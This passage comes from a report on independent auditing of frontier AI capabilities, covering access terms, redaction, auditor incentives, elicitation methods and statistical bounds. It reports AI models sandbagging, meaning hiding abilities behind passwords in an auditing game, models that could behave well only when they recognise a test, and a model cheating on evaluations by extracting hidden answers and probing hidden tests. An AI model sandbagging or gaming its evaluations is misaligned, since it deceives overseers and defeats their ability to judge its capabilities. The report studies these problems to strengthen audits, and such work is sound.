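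| Staff contact | Some technical staff | Open, outside the excluded subjects | Staff whom OpenAI has approved |
| Publication | A broad summary | No veto by Anthropic | Two reports |
| Redaction | OpenAI could redact, and the assessors could not disclose that it had | Narrow categories fixed in advance, and METR may dispute the cuts publicly | Confidential information, including evidence, and Apollo may explain how the cuts affect its conclusions |

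Payment arrangements are harder to compare. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that the group accepts no payment for its risk assessments, although companies have given it access to models and free use of them. OpenAI's general policy is to offer outside assessors payment that doesn't depend on the result. A relying party should also ask how much the assessor is paid, since an assessor that gets most of its income from one developer has a reason to please that developer even if no fee depends on a finding.

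Most of this work concerns safeguards and alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as its developer intends. A finding that a model has not tried to deceive its developer does not show whether the model can design a pathogen. OpenAI has also arranged outside tests of capability. Those for GPT-5 were separate from the embedded programme and covered the company's key risk areas, including offensive cybersecurity and planning laboratory work.

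Two reviews at Anthropic deal more directly with capability. SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the company's August risk report, in the tier that needs permission to publish. METR had earlier reviewed the company's assessment of the risks from AI that automates research. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* drew on five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version of its report and on written answers to more than two dozen questions. In both cases, the reviewers' main task was to judge the developer's own account. They might catch a bad argument, but they are less likely to find an ability that the developer has overlooked.

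### What readers lose when a report has gaps

Some redaction is unavoidable in a capability audit. The best proof that a model can attack a well-defended system may be a working attack, which nobody should publish. But a developer can also cite confidentiality to remove more than it needs to, and readers can't see what was removed.

Suppose developers review 100 audit reports before publication. They cut a serious finding from 20, cut a harmless trade secret from 10 and leave 70 unchanged. If auditors may not mention the cuts, readers can't tell the reports apart, and there is a 20% chance that any given report is missing a serious finding. If auditors must say when a developer has cut something, readers can trust that the 70 are complete, but each of the other 30 has a two-in-three chance of missing a serious finding. If auditors may also say whether a cut affected their conclusions, readers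 can identify the 20 reports that are missing a serious finding.

The summer pilot at OpenAI resembled the first of these situations, because METR and Redwood could not independently disclose the redactions. METR's terms at Anthropic and Apollo's at OpenAI are much better in this respect. Earlier in the year, METR had published the most useful kind of statement after assessing the risk from agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) says that, except where noted, none of the companies had redacted anything important to the report's conclusions.

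A report may also omit what the assessor heard in conversation. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo as saying it can't publish information from discussions with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. This rule would do less harm to a capability audit than it might seem, because an auditor who hears from an engineer that the model is oddly good at some task can test the model on it and, if the model succeeds, use that result as evidence instead of the remark.

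### Disagreement over the terms

Critics say that OpenAI's agreements fall well short of the "employee-like access" that Altman promised in September. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that the scopes are very narrow and that only two of the assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees. None of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Tomek Korbak, one of three safety employees OpenAI had fired, called the September promise "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to withdraw quietly.

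OpenAI replied that there are currently no standards for embedded evaluations, that it expects to deepen the relationships over time, and that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list. Mowshowitz seems right that OpenAI chose credible partners for valuable work that nobody had forced it to commission, and that the agreements do not keep Altman's promise.

The restriction on staff contact is probably the most damaging one for an auditor looking for unexpected abilities. A developer can hand over every document it considers relevant and still leave out an important ability, because the people who choose the documents don't know about it. A junior researcher might know, but if the developer also chooses which employees the auditor may meet, those employees are likely to repeat what the documents say.

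Developers' worries about confidentiality also have some basis. Reuters reports that they fear evaluators could take proprietary information to competitors, and that the two sides have discussed letting company employees observe the assessors or barring assessors from working at another developer at the same time. Anthropic has instead isolated the METR team, so that even METR researchers who work with the company on other projects can't see what the team is doing, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. Anthropic withholds its models' architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies, but says it will generally try to share such details when the stakes justify it. Isolating the team protects secrets without giving the developer influence over its findings, whereas an employee observing the assessors may discourage other staff from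 speaking freely.

Reuters also reports, citing unnamed people, that as recently as 5 October both Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish, and that Anthropic's position had softened by 8 October. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, though it does reserve the right to approve reports by firms new to the work. OpenAI said it was seeking only the removal of confidential information, not approval rights over whole reports.

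OpenAI is right that the industry has no settled standard, but it did have a published starting point. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) had appeared two months before OpenAI signed its agreements, and more than 200 researchers have since endorsed it. It has five conditions:

- Evaluators should keep full editorial control. No developer should own or govern them, have other significant business with them or make any payment depend on their findings.
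- Each developer should embed several organisations with different expertise, and let them say where they disagree.
- Evaluators should be able to publish their methods, findings and terms of access, and to speak freely to the company's board. Redaction should be time-limited and confined to a few protected interests, such as intellectual property and public safety.
- Evaluators need protection from retaliation, including funding that will continue if they report something unflattering.
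- Their access should match that of the company's own highly privileged employees, with private conversations with staff and exceptions only for the data of customers and other third parties.

Anthropic's agreement with METR comes close to meeting the last condition but excludes model architecture. OpenAI's agreement with Apollo doesn't meet it. A contract between one developer and one evaluator can't easily satisfy the funding condition, because the developer can always decline to renew.

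### Who chooses the auditor, and who pays

When developers choose and pay their own auditors, auditors known for leniency may win more work. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* makes this objection to several proposed laws on private verification. Its alternative is compulsory liability insurance, which would give insurers a financial reason to assess the risk accurately.

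A developer can also influence an auditor that takes no money. METR and Redwood stood by their findings on the Hugging Face incident and praised the access that OpenAI eventually gave them. But they also said that their decisions about drafting, editing and redacting the report were affected by a worry that they might deter developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents. Evaluators can do little without access, so the risk of losing it can influence them much as the risk of losing a fee would.

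The best evidence on how to fix such incentives comes from factory pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year randomized trial in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there with a high potential to pollute had to choose and pay private auditors, who measured their emissions and reported to the state regulator.

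The trial covered 473 factories and put 233 of them under new rules. The researchers randomly assigned auditors to these factories and paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent engineers back-checked the auditors' work by repeating some of the measurements, and in the second year the auditors' pay depended partly on their accuracy. The other factories continued as before.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates (fine soot and dust), but the engineers' measurements put the figure at 59%. The new rules made auditors about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory was within the limit. The factories then cut their emissions by about 0.21 standard deviations, presumably because they found it harder to ignore a regulator that had honest reports. Since the researchers introduced the changes together, the trial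 can't show how much each contributed.

Central payment should carry over to AI fairly easily. Random assignment is harder, because few organisations can test a frontier model for skill at biology or cyberattack, and those that test one well may be unable to test the other. A regulator could still pick an auditor at random from a short list for each subject. It would also have to guarantee that auditor's access, or the developer could still reward lenient auditors with better access.

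Back-checks depend on a reliable second measurement. In Gujarat, an engineer could return to the same chimney and measure it again. If a second team finds a dangerous capability in an AI model, the first team must have missed it or hidden it. If the second team also finds nothing, the model may lack the capability, or both teams may have failed to elicit it.

Suppose an auditor would gain G by hiding a dangerous capability that it has found. A back-check takes place with probability b and exposes the omission with probability d, and exposure would cost the auditor F. The auditor does better by reporting the capability if

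b × d × F > G

With G at 10, F at 100 and a back-check on one audit in five, an auditor who is sure to be exposed by a back-check expects to lose 20 by hiding the result, which is more than the gain of 10. If the second team would find the capability only 40% of the time, the expected loss falls to 8, and hiding the result becomes profitable. The regulator could make it unprofitable again by checking more than a quarter of audits. It would be cheaper to record every run automatically and keep the records where the auditor can't alter them. The second team could then look for the successful run in the records, and d would return to nearly 1.

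Such records can expose an auditor who lies about a success, but they won't show a capability the auditor failed to elicit. To catch that error, the second team has to try different methods and elicit more than the first did.

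## Drawing out what the model can do

To get a model's best performance, an auditor usually starts with better prompts, which need only an ordinary account. The auditor then moves on to methods that need more time, money or help from the developer.

| Step | Main cost | Access needed | When to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Experts' time | Ordinary queries | New wordings from people who know the subject no longer raise the score |
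| Repeated attempts | Computing, in proportion to the number of attempts | Generous query limits | Further attempts solve no new tasks |
| Tools and scaffolding | Engineers' time, sometimes weeks | The developer's recommended settings | Several different scaffolds give similar scores, and the transcripts show no software faults |
| Computing budget | Computing and waiting time | High limits on the length of a run | Doubling the budget adds almost nothing |
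| A model without refusals | Preparation by the developer, and tighter security | A version without filters or safety training | Refusals no longer explain any failures |
| Fine-tuning | Correct demonstrations and specialist staff | Permission to train a copy of the model | Scores stop rising on tasks that were not in the training |

The auditor may have to return to an earlier step. For example, if the scaffold keeps deleting the model's notes, the auditor has to fix the scaffold or a large computing budget will be wasted.

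### Prompts and repeated attempts

A prompt for a long task has to explain the working conditions as well as the task. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) reports that GPT-5 sometimes ended a run by offering more help to a user who did not exist. METR told the models how much of their budget was left. Auditors do best to compare wordings on practice tasks, because if they try 50 wordings on the real tasks, the top score will be partly due to luck.

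A model that gets a task wrong may get it right if allowed to answer again. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, a study led from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) let six models submit up to 999 answers to each task on five benchmarks. Counting a task as solved if any answer was right raised scores by 6 percentage points on FrontierMath and by 17 on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. The gain on that benchmark was 25 points when the models were told whether each answer was right and 9 when they were not.

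An auditor should give the model only the feedback that a real user could give. A hacker knows at once whether a break-in has worked and can tell the model to keep trying, but someone following a model's laboratory advice may not find out for weeks whether it worked. The number of answers worth allowing also varies by benchmark. Three answers were enough to get 90% of the gain from allowing more on FrontierMath, while Humanity's Last Exam took 12 or 13.

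### Tools and scaffolding

In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) ran five models with three scaffolds on a benchmark of general assistant tasks, such as searching the web and reading files. One scaffold alternated between thinking and acting, another made the model write a plan first, and the third divided the work among a planner, an actor and a reviewer. On the harder tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 28 points higher with the best scaffold than with the worst when Starace excluded runs affected by a software fault, and 14 points higher when those runs were counted as failures. The simplest scaffold had different tools from the other two, so its design may not explain the whole difference.

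On the harder tasks, the most capable Anthropic model gained the most from structured scaffolds, although Starace had predicted that more capable models would depend less on their scaffolds. GPT-5.5's scores differed by only 6 points across scaffolds. So an auditor can't assume that a scaffold that suited the last model will suit the next.

Developers' own scaffolds do not always outperform general-purpose ones. METR compared Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex with its own general-purpose scaffolds and found no significant difference. Claude Code came out ahead in 50.7% of resamples and Codex in 14.5%. METR also read transcripts of tasks on which the developers' scaffolds had done much worse than its own, and found that in some cases the scoring software had rejected correct answers because of stray spaces or line breaks.

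Good scaffolding takes time. Starace notes that METR once spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two models and did less for the others. An auditor who has only a week with a model needs several scaffolds ready beforehand.

### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that come without instructions, and people can solve all of them. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two headline scores for the model, 62.7% and 99.9%, both published on the same day in September 2026.

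The model was the same, but the harness (the software that connects it to the games) was different. With the Standard harness, which is the same for every developer's models, Astra kept only the notes it wrote. The Provider Adapter harness used OpenAI's features to preserve the model's private reasoning between requests and condense long histories.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness | Difference in points |
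|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

Memory affected Astra's score far more than reasoning effort did. With the reasoning setting at "none", Astra scored 34 points higher on the Provider Adapter than at maximum effort on the Standard harness. The Provider Adapter runs were also cheaper, at about $17,000 to $23,000 each compared with $26,000 to $50,000. An auditor with only the Standard harness could have tried every effort setting and still missed more than a third of the available score.

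Both scores are valid. The Standard harness compares models under the same conditions, while the Provider Adapter is closer to what OpenAI's customers can get. An audit for dangerous capabilities should use the more effective setup, because an attacker can use the developer's features too. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many outlets, including TNW itself, made the mistake of comparing Astra's 99.9% with the Provider Adapter to GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% with the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness.

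In July, OpenAI found out why GPT-5.6 Sol had scored low on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the score puzzled the company because the model had already beaten the video game Pokémon FireRed. Staff examined its attempts and saw that the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, and its oldest moves once the history grew long. Fixing both problems raised the score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, while the model produced a sixth as much output.

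### How much computing to spend

Auditors usually limit the number of tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes, in each run. AISI estimates the length of hacking task that a model can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled human. AISI's *More compute, more capability* puts this length at about 2 hours for the leading models with 2.5 million tokens per task, and about 14 hours with 50 million. Progress also looked faster with the larger budget, where the trend for models released over the past year was about 60% steeper.

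Runs with a limit of 50 million tokens are affordable. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a joint study by AISI and Irregular, gives an average cost of about $10 per run and a maximum below $60. At that average, five attempts at each of 71 tasks would cost about $3,550. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the limit rose from 10 million tokens to 50 million.

Longer tasks need larger token budgets. AISI estimates that a model needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for an hour's task, and billions for a week's work. The Last Ones is a simulated network attack that would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. An auditor who wants to know whether a model can do a week of skilled hacking will learn little from a test with a token budget sized for an hour's work.

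To see whether a budget is large enough, McFadyen and colleagues calculate how fast the success rate y is still rising at the largest budget tried, B:

rate of gain = [y(B) − y(B/2)] / log₁₀ 2

The gain from a larger token budget is measured in percentage points per tenfold increase, and a rate below 1 is treated as nearly flat. Suppose a model solves 57% of tasks with 25 million tokens and 60% with 50 million. The rate is 3 divided by 0.301 (the base-10 logarithm of 2), or about 10, so a larger budget would probably reveal more capability. In an audit with 355 runs, a rate below 1 means the last doubling produced at most one extra success. On AISI's shorter hacking tasks, all ten models still had rates above 1 at 50 million tokens.

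A curve can also flatten because of a time limit or a cap on the number of steps, so the auditor should check why the last runs ended before concluding that the model has reached its limit.

Irregular suggests another guide, the cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that worked. It starts high, falls as the budget grows, and rises again when hopeless runs go on too long. AISI suggests looking for the budget where it is lowest. That suits a customer deciding whether a model is worth using, but a state intelligence service may be willing to pay more than the minimum for a break-in, so an auditor of dangerous capabilities should test with budgets beyond that point.

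*When Agents Slow Down* (2026) compares extending a model's run with starting a new one on four benchmarks, with budgets from 100,000 to 100 million tokens. Every system kept improving as its run got longer, but eventually starting a new run helped more than extending the old one. McFadyen and colleagues found that splitting the budget across several runs worked best on question-and-answer tests and worst on tasks where the model's earlier actions change its surroundings.

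Extra computing does not always help. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark, raising the token budget from 16,000 to 10 million added only 0.3 points. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) reports higher scores with larger budgets on Cybench's hacking puzzles, but no meaningful improvement on BOTS v1, a test of cyber defence. METR quadrupled the budget for Claude Opus 4.5 with Claude Code, to 32 million tokens, and its preliminary estimate barely changed. AISI thinks extra computing helps most when a model can check its own work, for instance by running code or testing an exploit.

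Some published figures are low by design. AISI keeps a limit of 2.5 million tokens for its long-running trend, because without it the latest models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a time horizon. Those figures are useful for comparing models, but they are not good evidence that a model can't do something.

### Refusals and fine-tuning

If some failures were refusals, the auditor should repeat those tasks on a version without filters or safety training. Even that version may perform below its ability. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) trained models to hide abilities and then tried to recover those abilities. Training the models not to refuse did not work, but fine-tuning them on a single correct demonstration of the test task restored full performance every time.

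Training on demonstrations worked only when they came from the right task. In that experiment, a stronger model wrote the demonstrations. For the most capable models, there may be no stronger model, so an expert would have to write them. A correct demonstration of a dangerous task is also hazardous in itself.

Fine-tuning can also give a model abilities it did not have before. One training example is unlikely to teach it virology, but ten thousand might. If anyone can download the model, an attacker could give it the same training, so the auditor should count the new ability. If customers can only send it queries, the auditor should report the result separately.

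### Published research on older models

A relying party might read academic studies instead to save money. *Frontier Lag* (2026) measures how far the models tested in such studies lag behind the best ones. Gringras and Salahshoor searched a database for papers published from January 2022 to April 2026 and used a language model to identify 18,574 that tested named AI models in fields such as medicine, law and coding. They used Epoch AI's general index of capability to compare the best model in each paper with the best one publicly available at the time of the tests.

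In the revised version, the median paper was 10.45 index points behind. That is about 1.3 times the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, and the gap was growing by about 4 points a year. The exact size of the gap is uncertain because most papers don't give test dates. For those, Gringras and Salahshoor assumed a date 180 days before publication. Among 746 papers that did give a date, the median gap was only 3.5 points.

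The index gap mostly reflects the choice of old or cheap models, and it doesn't show how much results would have improved with better prompts or tools. Gringras and Salahshoor did not rerun any tests. They found that most papers leave out the details needed to judge elicitation. Of the papers with full text available that tested models capable of extended reasoning, only 21% stated whether the reasoning mode was on. Yet about half of all abstracts drew conclusions about AI in general. A paper's claim that AI cannot do a task may therefore be based only on the failure of a two-year-old model with its default settings.

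They had also expected papers with negative conclusions to be further behind than those with positive ones but found no such difference, so the lag is not a sign that sceptics choose weak models.

### Why developers and auditors miss the same abilities

When a developer and an auditor both miss a capability, it is often because neither has found the setup that draws it out. Both tend to use the same public benchmarks, similar scaffolds, and budgets that suited earlier models. An auditor who asks the developer for advice gets its best methods but also repeats its oversights.

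If an auditor copies the developer's test setup, it will miss the same capabilities the developer missed, and a second clean result adds nothing to the first. Suppose the developer's tests and the auditor's tests each miss 40% of dangerous capabilities. Both will miss the same 16% if their misses are independent, but the same 40% if the auditor copies the setup. The same problem limits the developer's assurances, such as OpenAI's statements about elicitation, which METR partly relied on in its assessment of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

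Developers have an advantage over outside auditors when success depends on how they trained the model, as with ARC-AGI-3. They also have a reason to investigate when a model does surprisingly badly at something customers want. OpenAI couldn't explain a low score on puzzle games, so it looked for the fault. It would have less reason to investigate a low score on designing pathogens, because that would be good news for the company.

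Outside specialists are most useful when they bring tools or knowledge that the developer lacks. Researchers at Google built Project Naptime, whose scaffolding made GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, far better at exploiting buffer overflows. But the low score it improved on came from a benchmark's standard setup, so the case doesn't prove that OpenAI had underestimated its model. It is hard to identify clear public cases of an auditor finding a dangerous capability that the developer had looked for and missed, partly because developers rarely publish their own estimates first. Such cases would be visible if developers submitted sealed forecasts of their models' capabilities before an audit.

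### Searching for deliberately hidden abilities

Taylor and colleagues, most of them at AISI, tested whether auditors could detect sandbagging. A red team of three or four people prepared five models. Two of the models underperformed on at least one test unless the prompt contained a password, so the organisers could verify that the ability was there. The other three performed normally but had harmless quirks that might look suspicious.

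A blue team of similar size had to work out which models were sandbagging, and on which tests. In the first phase, it had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and examine the models' internal activity. It missed one sandbagger and wrongly accused all three honest models, so it classified only one of the five correctly. In the second phase, it had 80 more hours and could fine-tune the models. It caught the sandbagger it had missed, but still classified only two of the five correctly, fewer than the average of 2.5 expected from random guessing.

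An earlier, easier trial game had gone better. With 40 person-hours and simpler models, transcripts and prompts mostly worked, although the blue team still missed one of the two sandbagging models.

The poor detection rate matters less for an auditor who only wants to know what a model can do, because that auditor can use the score after fine-tuning without settling why the first one was lower. Fine-tuning restored the full performance of every sandbagging model. It sometimes improved honest models too, so an improvement did not prove to the blue team that a model had been holding back.

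The experiment has important limits. The red team built the underperformance into the models, as a dishonest developer might, so these models may have been harder to detect than ones that learn to underperform by accident. Taylor and colleagues also warn that training may restore full performance more easily in these models than in models that hold back because of their own goals.

### How far to trust a clean record

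Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025), in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*, argue that tests will become uninformative if they ignore the possibility that a model recognises them. Their example is a coding assistant that has a 50% chance of being malicious. If a malicious assistant would insert a security flaw in 1% of tasks, 1,000 tests without a flaw reduce the chance that this one is malicious to less than 1 in 20,000. But if a malicious assistant can recognise tests and behaves well only during them, the chance stays at 50%.

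If a model can do a task in 1% of attempts, and the attempts are independent, 1,000 attempts would all fail in only about one audit in 23,000. The attempts are not independent if the model holds back in all of them or if the same fault in the scaffold spoils every run, and more attempts of the same kind can't fix either problem.

Evaluators still have some reasons to rely on their results. They can often read a model's written reasoning. In a case that Kovařík and colleagues reproduce, Claude 3.7 considered giving wrong answers on a biology test, suspected a test of its ethics, and gave the correct answers. GPT-5.5 also answered correctly even though it often suspected a test. Taylor and colleagues' models hid an ability without any visible reasoning, but the researchers concede that today's systems probably would not do this unprompted.

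Those reasons depend on the auditor having the right access. A clean result is some evidence against sandbagging if the auditor could read the model's reasoning and fine-tune it, but very little if the auditor could only send queries. An auditor short of time should address ordinary weak elicitation before sandbagging. The evidence that weak scaffolds and small budgets cause large errors is much stronger than the evidence that models sandbag in real audits, and an auditor can improve the scaffold or increase the budget without a theory of what the model is trying to do.

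### Testing the auditor with planted capabilities

A planted-capability trial can test how well an auditor finds hidden abilities. An independent team prepares some models with hidden abilities and others without them. The auditor examines them all without knowing which is which, using the same staff, time and access as in a real audit. The share of planted abilities that the auditor finds is an estimate of its sensitivity. The trial also measures the share of ordinary models that the auditor wrongly flags, because an auditor who flagged everything would have perfect sensitivity.

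AISI's game was too small to provide such an estimate, as Taylor and colleagues acknowledge. Finding one sandbagger out of two is consistent with a true detection rate of anything from about 1% to 99%. Even an auditor with a perfect record would have to find 29 planted abilities out of 29 to show, with 95% confidence, that its sensitivity is at least 90%, because

0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.047

The abilities should also differ in subject and in how the team hid them. Otherwise, the trial may measure only whether the auditor knows one technique.

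The trial is also limited because the team that plants a hidden ability must already know how to bring it out. It can't measure how often auditors miss abilities that nobody has learned to elicit, which is the main worry when the developer doesn't know its own model.

The organisers could partly solve this problem by choosing an older model whose abilities became clear only months after its release. They would give the auditor the tools available at the time and see whether the auditor finds those abilities. GPT-5.6 Sol would be a good candidate, with the original ARC-AGI-3 harness as the starting point. The organisers would have to recruit auditors who had not read about the two settings that tripled the model's score.

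## Calculating and reporting what the result supports

An auditor that has practised on planted capabilities has a rough estimate of its sensitivity. A relying party can use that estimate to work out how much reassurance to take from a clean result, one in which the auditor found nothing.

Suppose 10% of models like this one have a certain dangerous capability. The auditor finds it in 60% of the models that have it and wrongly reports it in 5% of those that don't, for example because a model memorized the test answers. Of 1,000 such models, 100 have the capability, and the auditor misses 40 of them. The other 900 lack it, and the auditor clears 855. Of the 895 models cleared in total, 40, or 4.5%, have the capability.

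If π is the chance that the model has the capability before the audit, s is the sensitivity and f is the rate of false alarms, Bayes' rule gives

chance of the capability after a clean result = π(1 − s) / [π(1 − s) + (1 − π)(1 − f)]

Raising the sensitivity to 90% lowers the chance that a model has the capability after an audit fails to find it to 1.2%. Reducing false alarms barely helps, since the chance would still be 4.3% with none at all. False alarms matter more when the auditor reports the capability, because only 60 of those 105 reports would be right. But the auditor can check whether the model really did the task when it appears to succeed, whereas a missed capability leaves no success to check.

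The starting probability matters as much as the sensitivity.

| Chance of the capability before the audit | After a clean result at 60% sensitivity | After a clean result at 90% sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 4.5% | 1.2% |
| 30% | 15% | 4.3% |
| 50% | 30% | 9.5% |

If a developer has a good record of sealed forecasts, its latest forecast is a sensible starting probability. If it doesn't know its own model, the relying party needs another basis, such as how many models of similar general ability turned out to have the capability. An insurer and a regulator may reasonably choose different starting probabilities, so the auditor should publish its sensitivity and let readers supply their own. If the auditor publishes only "4.5%", readers can't see that the result depends on the auditor's own guess at the starting probability.

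### What a second clean audit adds

If a second auditor also has a sensitivity of 60% and its errors are independent of the first auditor's, it misses 16 of the 40 dangerous models that the first one missed. After two clean results, the chance that a model has the capability falls to 1.9%. If the second auditor repeats all of the first one's errors, the chance stays at 4.5%.

Most pairs of audits fall somewhere between independence and complete overlap. Even when neither auditor copies the other, their misses overlap because some abilities are harder for everyone to elicit. Suppose each auditor finds 90% of the easier half of dangerous capabilities and 30% of the harder half, or 60% overall. Both then miss 1% of the easier half and 49% of the harder half. That averages 25%, compared with 16% if their misses were independent, and two clean results leave a 3.0% chance that the model has the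 capability.

Auditors who reuse the developer's methods share more of its errors, and even a careful audit can depend on the developer. METR (2026) assessed GPT-5.6 Sol before release, using OpenAI's guide to setting up its Codex harness. METR couldn't get a reliable figure from its own tests, so it relied on other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI and on the long-term trend. It concluded that the model was not far beyond the state of the art and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. That judgement was reasonable, and METR was open about how it reached it, but a relying party shouldn't count it as a second clean result alongside OpenAI's own, because both depend partly on OpenAI's scores.

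### No successes in thirty tries

Suppose a model succeeds at a task with probability p on each try. The chance that n independent tries all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which that chance falls to 5%:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

After 30 failures, the bound is about 9.5%. For larger numbers of failures, n, 3/n is a good approximation. Even a low success rate can matter because an attacker can keep trying. A model that succeeds 1% of the time has a 39% chance of at least one success in 50 tries.

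| Failures in a row | 95% upper bound on the success rate | Chance of at least one success in 50 tries, at that bound |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | Nearly 100% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 99% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 78% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 39% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 14% |

To be 95% confident that an attacker with 50 tries has less than a 10% chance of any success, an auditor needs about 1,400 failures in a row. For the same confidence and the same 10% limit, the auditor always needs about 28 times as many tries as the attacker will make. That is practical for a short question but not for a simulated network attack that runs for hours.

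Counting tries can also overstate the evidence. Thirty tries might be ten runs of each of three tasks. If runs of the same task always give the same result, the auditor has only three independent observations, and the bound rises from 9.5% to 63%.

Auditors who report no successes need to state how many attempts there were and how they were distributed. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff judged none of the designs useful. This result would be much stronger evidence that the models lack the ability if they had produced 300 designs rather than three.

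All these bounds apply only to the setup that the auditor used.

### Three in ten and six in ten

Small samples make successes hard to compare too. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model completed The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network, in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI later received a newer checkpoint, which completed it in 6 of 10, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

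The success rate doubled, but the exact 95% intervals are 7% to 65% for the earlier checkpoint and 26% to 88% for the newer one. Two equally good checkpoints with nine successes between them would still differ by three or more successes 37% of the time. The overlapping intervals don't prove that the checkpoints were equal, though. To have a good chance of telling a true rate of 30% from one of 60%, AISI would have needed about 40 attempts with each checkpoint.

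An auditor can learn more from ten expensive runs by recording how far each one went. The Last Ones has 32 steps, of which the first Mythos Preview checkpoint completed 22 on average and Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16. If neither model had ever finished, a count of finished attacks alone would not have shown this difference.

AISI also has a simulated attack on industrial equipment, called Cooling Tower. The earlier checkpoint could not complete it. AISI warned that this didn't necessarily mean the model was bad at attacking industrial systems, because it got stuck on the ordinary office-network part. A month later, the newer checkpoint completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts. Further training may have made the difference, but chance could have contributed. Ten failures in a row would have left an upper bound of 26% on the success rate, and at that rate three successes in the next ten attempts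 would not be surprising.

When a model solves every task, the auditor cannot tell where its abilities end. AISI's set of shorter hacking tasks includes only six that would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time. If those six were a random sample of such tasks, AISI could be 95% confident only that the model can solve at least 61% of such tasks. The longest would take an expert 12 hours, so the result doesn't show how well the model would do on longer ones. METR also had few long tasks. The Decoder reports that only five of METR's 228 tasks were 16 hours or longer.

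METR has since added much longer and more open-ended tasks, but its 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), describes capabilities as getting harder to measure.

### One model with three time horizons

METR had trouble deciding what counted as a success when it tried to estimate GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon, the length of task the model completes half the time. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same harness. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. In others, it used its intermediate submissions to find out what was in the hidden tests.

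| How METR scored the cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range that the tasks can measure reliably |

METR does not consider any of these a robust measurement. Each depends on a different assumption about what the model would have done without cheating. Suppose a model honestly solves three of ten long tasks, honestly fails two and cheats on five. Its score is 30% if cheating counts as failure and 80% if it counts as success. Discarding the five tasks it cheated on gives 60%, which is right only if the model would have honestly solved the same share of them. That is doubtful when cheating is concentrated in one kind of task. When METR discarded the cheating attempts, it had no data left for several of its most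 informative long tasks.

If a model cheats by exploiting a loophole in a task, the auditor should ideally close the loophole and run the task again. If there isn't time, the auditor should publish the figure under every scoring rule and mark the rule it chose in advance as the main one. The gap between the highest and lowest figures shows how much the result depends on the scoring rule. An auditor measuring hacking skill should also examine the cheating itself, because a model that breaks into the software grading it has demonstrated some of that skill.

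### A trial that found no significant difference

Some audits measure what people can do with a model's help. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience and randomly gave half of them access to leading AI models and the internet, and the other half access to the internet only. Over eight weeks, participants worked alone on five tasks that together imitate building a virus from its genetic sequence. The models ran without safety classifiers.

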